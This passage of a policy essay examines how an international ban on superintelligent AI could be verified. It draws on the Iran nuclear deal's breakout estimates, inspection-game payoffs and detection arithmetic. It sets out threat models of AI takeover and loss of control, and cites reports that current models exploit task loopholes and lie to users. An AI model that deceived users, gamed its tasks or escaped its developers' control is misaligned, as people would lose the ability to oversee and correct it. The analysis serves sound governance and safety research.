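The deal also set a procedure for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification, a step with no deadline. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to settle the matter. After that, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes. Iran then had three days to carry it out. These 24 days are about 7 per cent of a one-year breakout time, which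 left time to respond. If breakout took a week, the same procedure would end more than two weeks after Iran had enough material for a weapon.

### From a year to a week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits in small, mostly public steps. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) lists them by date. Iran passed the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019 and the 300 kg stockpile limit in August, and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. Heinonen had warned in 2015 of such a "creep-out", in which a state gradually pushes the limits of what the others will tolerate.

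Estimates of breakout time fell accordingly. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) gives the figure for 2020. General Mark Milley gave the figure for 2023 in testimony to Congress, quoted in an older Congressional Research Service paper on the Federation of American Scientists website.

| Date | Estimated time to make the uranium for one bomb | Who estimated it |
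|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | About 3 months | Heinonen |
| From January 2016 | At least 1 year | US government |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | Milley |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

The estimates are not strictly comparable, because they may rest on different assumptions about centrifuge output and the amount of uranium per bomb. But these differences cannot explain a fall in breakout time from a year to a week. Most of the fall came from Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and from newer centrifuges that do several times the work of the old ones.

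Iran reduced inspectors' access in the same years that they needed more of it because breakout time was shorter. In February 2021 it stopped applying the deal's extra transparency measures and withheld the data recorded by the IAEA's monitoring devices. In June 2022 it removed the devices, though it let inspectors put some back a year later. Inspectors still visited the declared plants often, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

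### What inspectors know after the strikes

The IAEA carried out near-daily inspections in Iran until June 2025, when Israel bombed the country's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. A second, longer war began in February 2026, with heavy fighting until April.

The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency considers enough for about ten bombs if enriched further (reported by Scientific American). In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

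The same report also raised concerns about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

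Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack.

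Holdren concludes that nobody can publicly state Iran's current breakout time, because nobody outside Iran knows how much of its enriched uranium it can reach or how many of its centrifuges survived. In his scenario, Iran recovers a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and 1 per cent of its centrifuges, which might give it a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year. It could then make enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months. By the same arithmetic, the material for the first bomb would take about seven weeks.

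The strikes lengthened breakout time by destroying or badly damaging Iran's known enrichment plants. But they also ended the inspections that had kept track of its stock of uranium, which has already undergone nearly all the enrichment needed for ten bombs.

### What the breakout figure left out

Critics of the breakout figure point out that it measures only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, not to build the rest of the weapon. Iran would have to turn the uranium gas from its centrifuges into metal, cast and machine it, and combine it with working explosives and a working firing system. When the deal was concluded, American intelligence thought these other steps would take Iran about a year and could run in parallel with enrichment. A State Department official still estimated about a year in April 2022, although Milley said "several months" in 2023.

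Between 2016 and 2022 the official breakout time fell from a year to a week, yet the official time to a finished bomb stayed at about a year. On these figures, the deal's collapse hardly brought an Iranian bomb closer, but it reduced the warning other governments could expect from enrichment, the step they were best able to watch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enrichment gets so much attention because it needs large or detectable facilities, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories. Breakout time covers only the production of material, so it is a poor forecast of when a bomb will exist, but it is a cautious measure for a negotiator who doubts that anyone would notice the remaining work.

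A more serious criticism is that the one-year estimate covered only declared facilities, though American officials had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Allison and Herzog call using declared facilities "sprinting" and using secret ones "hiding". Heinonen called the secret route "sneak-out", also known in the arms control literature as covert breakout, and thought it the hardest violation to detect.

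Lincy and Milhollin note that no country has ever diverted inspected material and raced to build a bomb. They think this is probably because a state that tried would risk being detected before it succeeded and invite an attack on the sites it was using. This could be evidence that inspections work, since they made this route unattractive. But it also means that breakout time, the number at the centre of the deal, applied to a route that Iran was unlikely to take.

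A state can combine the two routes by enriching uranium partway at a declared plant and finishing at a small secret one. Lincy and Milhollin consider a secret site with 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges, about as many as Iran had intended for Fordow, which it built in secret. The site would cover about twice the area of a hockey rink. It would take four months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb starting from natural uranium, but only days or weeks starting from Iran's stock of uranium already enriched to 20 or 60 per cent. These estimates exclude the time needed to build the site.

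So the limit on the stock also helped against covert breakout, because it meant any secret plant had to be large or slow. The criticism still partly holds, because the deal gave other governments no calculated minimum warning time for a secret plant. They had to rely on tracking ore and centrifuge parts, on intelligence, and on the IAEA's wider rights of access. American and IAEA officials said they were confident of catching either kind of breakout. Heinonen was less sure, because several earlier nuclear programmes had surprised inspectors and intelligence agencies.

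### Trading limits against inspections

Limits and inspections can at least partly substitute for one another. A state that wants fewer inspections can offer to keep less uranium, or it can offer more access in exchange for keeping more. Suppose inspectors visit a plant once a month and discover any violation on their next visit. If breakout takes a year, other governments have at least 11 months left to respond. If breakout takes a week, the state could have enough material for a bomb more than three weeks before the inspectors arrive. Even daily visits would then leave only six days to respond, less than Heinonen allowed for the IAEA's board to take formal action.

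The IAEA's timeliness goals also call for more frequent checks on material closer to weapons use, with a check every month for unirradiated highly enriched uranium and every year for uranium enriched below 20 per cent. The MIRI draft similarly exempts the smallest chip clusters.

Limits and inspection can only partly replace each other. Without some inspection, nobody can tell whether a state is keeping to its limits, and Iran's present stock shows how quickly that knowledge disappears. Inspection also needs limits. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by an American government panel, warned that inspecting "an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy" would not be "an adequate safeguard" (quoted in Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

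The right balance also changes as the inspected state learns. Before the strikes, State Department officials said that if Iran went back to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would rise but stay below a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. Negotiators would have needed tighter limits to get the full year back.

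## Could a single undetected training run be decisive?

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium is enough for roughly one bomb. A state with one bomb is dangerous, but the nuclear powers can still deter it, and it needs the same amount of uranium again to build a second. A superintelligence, by contrast, might find a way around the forces that would otherwise deter its owner, and its owner might be able to copy it onto as many chips as were available. If so, the first superintelligence would be a militarily significant violation by itself.

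Most illegal training runs would not be decisive. With present methods, a run at twice the MIRI draft's limit would produce a model well short of today's frontier. A run is significant if missing it would leave the other parties unable to respond.

### The case that one run is enough

The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument, with details from MIRI's governance team, goes roughly like this:

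1. A training run produces an AI that can do AI research as well as human experts.
2. That AI designs better successors, which do the research faster still. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.
3. The developers cannot control the result, because nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal.
4. The system pursues some other goal, and humanity dies, either because people might interfere or as a side effect.

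On this view, the builder's identity and motives don't matter. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with current methods. In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI writes that one incautious project could cancel out the restraint of all the member states.

The claim about control rests on how developers make these systems. An automated process sets the weights, and engineers can't write a goal into them or reliably predict what the model will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

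Others expect the developers to keep control, and fear whoever the developers work for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as an example of the reasoning behind a race. The first two steps are the same in this version, but the run ends in victory for whoever broke the ban.

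Many readers of the book accept only part of its argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates the claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity from the stronger claim that it almost surely would, and disagrees with about half of the book. Lawfare's review calls the central thesis unproven. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. A 10 per cent chance is far from near-certainty, but a government that accepted it would still have good reason to treat one successful run as significant.

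### Does AI research feed on itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains why this might not happen. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something AI cannot supply, such as chips for experiments.

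They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. A secret project would be in a similar position, because hiring people or buying chips would risk exposure.

Their answer depends on how much a better model speeds up research. They estimate that training algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while AI research effort has also roughly tripled. To keep up that pace, research effort has to triple each time efficiency triples, and progress accelerates only if effort grows by more than that. By their figures, a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to make research three times as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive per point.

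The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, scores 16 points above the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent for each point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency would not double research effort, and progress would slow without more people or chips.

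Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gain was probably rising, so the gain from the latest models may be closer to 15 per cent than the average is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

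Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also indicates that AI development is not yet self-sustaining. Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research staff and had not dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its judgment agrees with the outside calculation.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress vary widely. In an August 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an outstanding record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Clark's prediction could come true without an intelligence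 explosion, because each successor might be only slightly better than the last.

Unless AI systems can take over the work of improving AI, a secret project would have to advance through larger training runs and many rounds of experiments, and inspectors would have a chance to catch each one. If AI systems can do that work, the decisive run could be the one that produces an automated researcher, well before anything superintelligent exists. This is why Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before that point.

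### What a hidden project would lack

Developers do a great deal of computing before a successful run, so the phrase "a single run" is somewhat misleading. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product.

After the run, the project would have to split the same hidden stock of chips between running its new AI researchers and testing their ideas. It is unclear how far smarter researchers could make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure this as inconclusive. They also cite evidence that algorithmic improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which would put a small project at a further disadvantage.

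How much a lack of chips would hold back a secret project depends on what everyone else is doing. Under the MIRI draft, the other states have stopped, so a secret project that improves its models slowly would still pull ahead. Under Plan A, rivals keep improving their models with billions of H100-equivalents, and a secret project has to overtake them with whatever chips it has hidden.

Even a very capable model would then need weapons to defeat a major state, and making them in quantity would require factories, robots and electricity, which satellites can detect. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would also require the ability to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A state that broke the ban would struggle to dictate terms to a rival if it could not find the submarines that rival could use to retaliate.

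This objection is more convincing under the MIRI draft than under Plan A. In a world that had halted AI, a secret superintelligence would have to build most of its industry from scratch. Under Plan A, enormous data centres and a large robot workforce might already exist, and the secret system could try to take them over.

But destroying things takes less industrial capacity than winning a war. Scher and colleagues mention biological weapons, which may be far cheaper to use than to defend against, and new methods of psychological manipulation. Neither requires a visible army of robots. So the need for factories is a good reason to doubt that a hidden training run would quickly bring military victory, but a weaker reason to think an uncontrolled system would be harmless.

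A lead might also be temporary. Katzke and Futerman argue that if capabilities grow gradually, rivals can see where a project is heading and then match it, steal its weights or attack it. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They conclude that only a very sudden jump in capabilities is likely to give one state a decisive advantage.

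They had an open race in mind, and their reasoning is less reassuring about a secret project under a ban. Rivals cannot respond to a project they have not noticed. Rivals that have obeyed the ban also cannot match it quickly, because they would have to restart development with methods that might be years old. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would be incredibly difficult to keep secret, since it would need a massive data centre. Even if they are right about detection, it does not follow that an undetected run would be harmless.

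### Victory and loss of control

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a takeover by AI from a takeover by the people who control it. Either would be decisive, but a government's motive to cheat depends on which one it expects. It has a great deal to gain by cheating if it expects to control its superintelligence, but nothing to gain if it expects to lose control, because it would die along with everyone else.

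Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book. They argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join the ban and help enforce it. They accept that a reckless government might cheat if it believed superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but they still call for monitoring and, if necessary, military force, because some leaders may believe them.

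Their comparison with North Korea is less reassuring than they suggest, because with superintelligence the dangerous part is building it. They note that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die, but it did build them, in defiance of international law.

People who take the danger seriously have also kept building AI. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk, who calls AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. A government could likewise join because it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway.

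A government that believes it would lose control of a superintelligence has no motive to build one, but it may have other reasons to violate the ban by taking smaller steps toward one. It might secretly want an AI somewhat better than its rivals' at breaking into computers or designing weapons, and trust itself to stop there. It could sincerely support a low limit for everyone and still exceed it a little.

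### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that even governments that want to win a race to superintelligence should fear losing control of it. States would race because they expected a decisive military advantage, which would have to arrive too quickly for rivals to respond. That speed would also leave engineers very little time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on its weaker predecessors might fail. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. A government that expects a larger advantage should therefore expect the attempt to be more dangerous.

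They also warn that rivals who notice the project may attack it, and that the few people in control of a superintelligence could overthrow their own government.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats superintelligence as an ordinary weapon, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A confident government could agree that a rapid leap raises the risk and still trust its engineers to keep control. The danger of a coup might also fail to deter a dictator who expected to control the system himself.

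They describe the choice between restraint and racing as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs for one state:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 10 | 0 |
| State cheats | 2 | 1 |

If the rival complies, complying is worth 10 and cheating only 2. If the rival cheats, cheating is worth 1 and complying 0. So the only reason to cheat is suspicion that the rival is cheating, but in a prisoner's dilemma, cheating is the better choice whatever the rival does.

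The payoffs also determine how much trust is needed. Let *p* be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is worth 10*p* on average, and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Complying is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

But this result depends on the payoffs. If cheating while the rival complied were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would comply. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone could not make a state comply without some penalty for cheating. A government that believed the 95 per cent odds of wealth and power might well value cheating that highly.

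The model also assumes two rational, well-informed states. A single undetected run could be decisive if just one government, or one faction with access to enough chips, misjudged the odds.

Another of their examples shows how fear can lead even a reluctant state to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, building looks like the smaller risk. Verification could reverse this choice, but only if it convinced the United States that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

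### The safety margin

The drafters of a ban can make a decisive first violation less likely by setting the compute limit far below the level they consider dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the reason its draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run would cost around a million dollars, and MIRI thought that even the much larger frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

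Nobody knows how much training compute superintelligence would need. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It also admits that the 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a "gamble" that this much compute would not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement began.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit would then be a thousandth of that. A party that cheated by training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the limit tenfold but would have used only 1 per cent of the compute needed for superintelligence. That breach would not be militarily significant in Nitze's sense. If the other parties detected it, they would still have time to respond.

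They would lose this warning if the cheat skipped the smaller runs and saved its chips for the large one, but it would probably have to experiment first. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a final run of 10²⁷ FLOP would come with 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of other work. A project that stole or copied proven methods could manage with less, but it would still have to assemble far more than 16 H100s, and doing that in secret would itself breach the MIRI draft.

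The warning may also be hard to interpret, because the size of a run would not show its purpose. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could be the start of an attempt at superintelligence, or the work of a government that wants a modest advantage and intends to stop. Under the MIRI draft's legal presumption, both count as attempts at superintelligence, which makes a response quicker but may make it harsher than the violation deserves.

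Better algorithms would shrink the margin. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would disappear in a little over six years. MIRI expected an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect, and by then the margin would have shrunk by a factor of three to nine. MIRI also says that recent data suggest a much faster trend.

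A sudden discovery could be worse than steady progress, because it might come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. That was equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that a limit in FLOP would offer no protection. To enforce the MIRI draft's research restrictions, inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods from before the agreement, but they could not check runs on a cluster they had not found.

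A violator can also save compute by starting from one of the older models that would stay in use under the MIRI draft. If someone discovered how to get much more capability from additional training, or from letting a model work longer on each problem, most of the computing for a dangerous system might already have been done legally.

Plan A deliberately gives up much of the margin by letting legal AI systems improve until they match the best human experts. A secret project that obtained the weights of one of those systems might then need only a small improvement to reach the danger level, and the first breach that inspectors had any chance of detecting could be decisive.

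## How confident must detection be?

If the first serious breach of a ban could be decisive, inspectors may get only one chance to catch it. The required probability of detection depends on what the parties want from verification.

Krass's figures of 30 per cent for deterrence and 90 per cent for assurance reflect different standards. Verification meets the deterrence standard if detection is likely enough that a party would expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. It meets the assurance standard if detection is likely enough to keep the chance of a successful violation at a level the parties will tolerate. Under both standards, detection counts only if it happens within the response window.

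### When cheating stops paying

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious mathematical work on deterrence by inspection to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned it. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks on a party that might gain by breaking the rules and will plan any violation with the inspector in mind. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the best scheme induces the other party to obey.

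Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger who travels without a ticket saves the fare but pays a fine if inspected. On average, dodging the fare saves no money once the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in 20 is enough.

The same reasoning works for a treaty. Let T be what a government gains from successful cheating, C what it gets from compliance, and R what it gets if the other parties catch it. If they catch it with probability *p*, cheating is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)T on average. Cheating does not pay if this is no more than C:

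*p*R + (1 − *p*)T ≤ C

T − C ≤ *p*(T − R)

***p* ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)**

Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to mutual compliance, 1 to a race and 2 to successful cheating. Suppose a government instead values successful cheating at 20, and if it is caught, the race resumes and it gets 1. It then does better by complying if the probability of detection is above (20 − 10) ÷ (20 − 1), or 53 per cent.

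The threshold rises with the prize and falls as the penalty gets harsher. This table keeps compliance at 10 and varies the other two payoffs:

| Value of successful cheating | If caught, 1 (the race resumes) | If caught, −20 | If caught, −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 53% | 25% | 8% |
| 100 | 91% | 75% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Harsh penalties substitute well for detection when the gain from cheating is modest, but poorly when it is enormous. A government that expects "complete dominance" from superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner does, belongs near the bottom of the table. To deter it, the other parties might need a 90 per cent chance of catching it, even if they threatened to destroy its data centres.

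Estimates for AI agreements tend to be lower because they assume that a successful cheater gains less. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates a threshold of about 32 per cent from illustrative payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement verified by secure processors attached to AI chips. It assumes that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent, so a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of winning for cheating to look rational.

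That result follows if compliance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. The government then breaks even on cheating if it has a 74 per cent chance of winning, because 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. Inspectors would have to stop only about one attempt in four. But if the government valued winning at 10 instead of 1.5, it would break even with an 11 per cent chance, and inspectors would have to stop about nine attempts in ten.

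### Keeping up the inspections

The formula assumes that inspectors keep checking at the promised rate. But if every passenger buys a ticket, the inspectors collect no fines, and the transport company is tempted to cut back on checks. Passengers then start dodging fares again. In Avenhaus's model, the two sides settle at a point where a few passengers still dodge. With a €60 fine and checks that cost €1.50 each, 2.5 per cent of passengers would do so.

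Munich did worse in practice. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

A superintelligence ban could not tolerate a low but steady rate of cheating. In the theory of inspection games, the usual remedy is for the inspector to announce a procedure in advance and commit to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, say that various international safeguards systems already do this. To do the same, the parties to a ban would have to keep paying for inspections even when inspectors found nothing for long periods.

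A fixed quota of inspections creates another problem, because the inspected state can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector who can commit to a random strategy deters the other side from cheating as long as inspections remain. The quotas in the test-ban talks would have had this weakness. If the Americans had used all three of their annual inspections by June, the Soviet Union could have tested underground for the rest of the year without risking an inspection.

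### Governments that would cheat anyway

Inspectors can estimate their own chance of detecting a violation, but T, C and R depend on what the inspected government wants and believes. Akira Okada writes in his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that technical parameters are enough to work out how to detect a violation quickly, but that analyzing deterrence also requires "political parameters". A ban that deters one government may therefore fail to deter its successor.

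Leaders may misjudge their odds of being caught. Consider again the government that values successful cheating at 20 and has a threshold of 53 per cent. Suppose inspectors would catch it 70 per cent of the time, but its intelligence chief estimates the chance at 40 per cent. On his estimate, cheating is worth 12.4 and compliance only 10, so the government cheats.

Leaders may also discount the danger of the technology. Suppose a controlled superintelligence would be worth 100 to a government, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the government would lose control of it and get nothing. The expected value of building it is then 20. A leader who ignores the danger values it at 100, which raises the detection probability needed to deter him from 53 to 91 per cent.

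Leaders who expect to lose anyway are the hardest to deter. A leader who fears a coup, or is convinced that a rival is about to break the ban, puts little value on compliance. If C falls from 10 to 2 in the same example, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. If C falls below R, no inspection can deter him, because he would rather risk getting caught than comply.

Inspections can reduce the value of compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also expose a state's military weaknesses. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. In the formula,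 extra access raises *p* but may also lower C, which would raise the threshold.

Some governments are easier to deter than the formula implies, because they want to be nearly certain of escaping detection. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a nuclear test would have to be smaller than the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive for the tester to be 90 per cent confident of evading the global seismic network (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). A government that required 90 per cent confidence would give up at a 15 per cent chance of detection.

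Many agreements need only deter most governments most of the time, because they can tolerate some violations. A passenger who dodges a fare may pay on later trips, and the missiles that the Soviet Union gave its allies did not upset the military balance. But at a detection threshold of 53 per cent, almost half of any attempts would go undetected, and at Gan's threshold of 32 per cent, 68 per cent would. If a single success is irreversible, the parties also need to know how often somebody would try.

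### How the risk builds up over the years

Let *a* be the chance that somebody attempts a violation in a given year, and *m* the chance that inspectors miss it. The chance of an undetected violation that year is *a* × *m*. Over *n* years it becomes:

**1 − (1 − *a* × *m*)ⁿ**

Even a small yearly risk of missing an attempt adds up over time. If, for illustration, there is a 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year and inspectors miss 30 per cent of attempts, the risk of an undetected attempt is 1.5 per cent a year, but 26 per cent over 20 years.

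| Share of attempts missed | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

The assurance standard runs this calculation backwards, from the total risk the parties will tolerate to the detection probability they need. When the risk is small, it is roughly *a* × *m* × *n*. If the parties will tolerate a total risk L, they need:

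**detection probability ≥ 1 − L ÷ (*a* × *n*)**

The expected number of attempts while the ban lasts is *a* × *n*. A 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year for 20 years gives one expected attempt. If the acceptable risk of that attempt going undetected is 1 per cent, verification must detect 99 per cent of attempts, compared with the 53 per cent that was enough to deter in the earlier example.

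Fewer attempts would help as much as better detection. If the yearly chance of an attempt, *a*, were 1 per cent instead of 5, inspectors could miss 30 per cent of attempts and the 20-year risk would still be only about 6 per cent. So deterrence adds to assurance, even though it can't guarantee it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments that understand the danger to want a ban to succeed, which amounts to predicting that *a* would be low, but inspectors can do less to measure *a* than the other numbers in this estimate.

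The constant yearly rates are a simplification. Attempts may cluster in an international crisis, when several governments lose confidence in the ban at once. Detection may get easier as inspectors gain practice, or harder as algorithms become more efficient. The calculation also counts every undetected attempt, including those that would fail for technical reasons, and assumes that the parties stop every attempt they detect.

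### Combining imperfect methods

No single method is likely to detect 99 per cent of attempts, so a ban would have to combine several. Suppose satellites, chip accounting and interviews with researchers each have a 60 per cent chance of revealing a secret project. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, so together they would detect about 94 per cent of projects.

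The three methods may fail for the same reason, though, as in the Mershon Center's SALT II calculation. Suppose one secret project in five uses too few chips and people for any of the three methods to reveal it, and each method has a 75 per cent chance of detecting any other project. Each method's overall detection rate is still 60 per cent, but the combined rate is 79 per cent instead of 94. Adding more methods of the same sort would never raise it above 80 per cent.

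Avenhaus and Okada avoid this mistake by multiplying conditional probabilities. For the second method, they use the probability that it misses a violation the first has already missed. In the example, the first method misses 40 per cent of projects, the second misses 63 per cent of those, and the third misses 85 per cent of the projects that both missed. The third method adds very little, even though it would be as good as the others if used alone.

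*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several difficulties that could weaken many verification methods at once. More efficient algorithms would let a project use fewer chips, which makes its purchases, electricity use and buildings harder to spot. Distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, would have a similar effect. But a whistleblower may know about a project however few chips it uses. Adding a mediocre method of a different kind may therefore improve detection more than adding another good method of counting chips.

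Each extra method also adds false alarms. If three independent methods each wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent parties, and inspectors treat any flag as an alarm, about 14 per cent of innocent parties will trigger a false alarm.

### What an alarm proves

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of the parties under inspection are violating the ban. Inspectors flag 90 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of innocent parties, about the highest false-alarm rate the IAEA usually accepts. Among 1,000 such cases there would be 20 violators, of whom inspectors would flag 18. They would also flag 49 of the 980 innocent parties. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

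**chance that a flagged party is guilty = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%**

The alarm has raised the probability of guilt from 2 to 27 per cent, which is enough to justify an investigation. But if the other parties bombed a data centre whenever inspectors raised an alarm, nearly three-quarters of the data centres they bombed would belong to innocent parties. If the 5 per cent false-alarm rate is yearly, an honest party would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years.

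On these numbers, an immediate strike is better than doing nothing if missing a real violation is more than 2.7 times as bad as attacking an innocent party. People who expect a missed violation to kill everyone will think it is far worse than that, so some would still act at once. But a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also start a catastrophic war, and that risk matters even on an extreme view of superintelligence.

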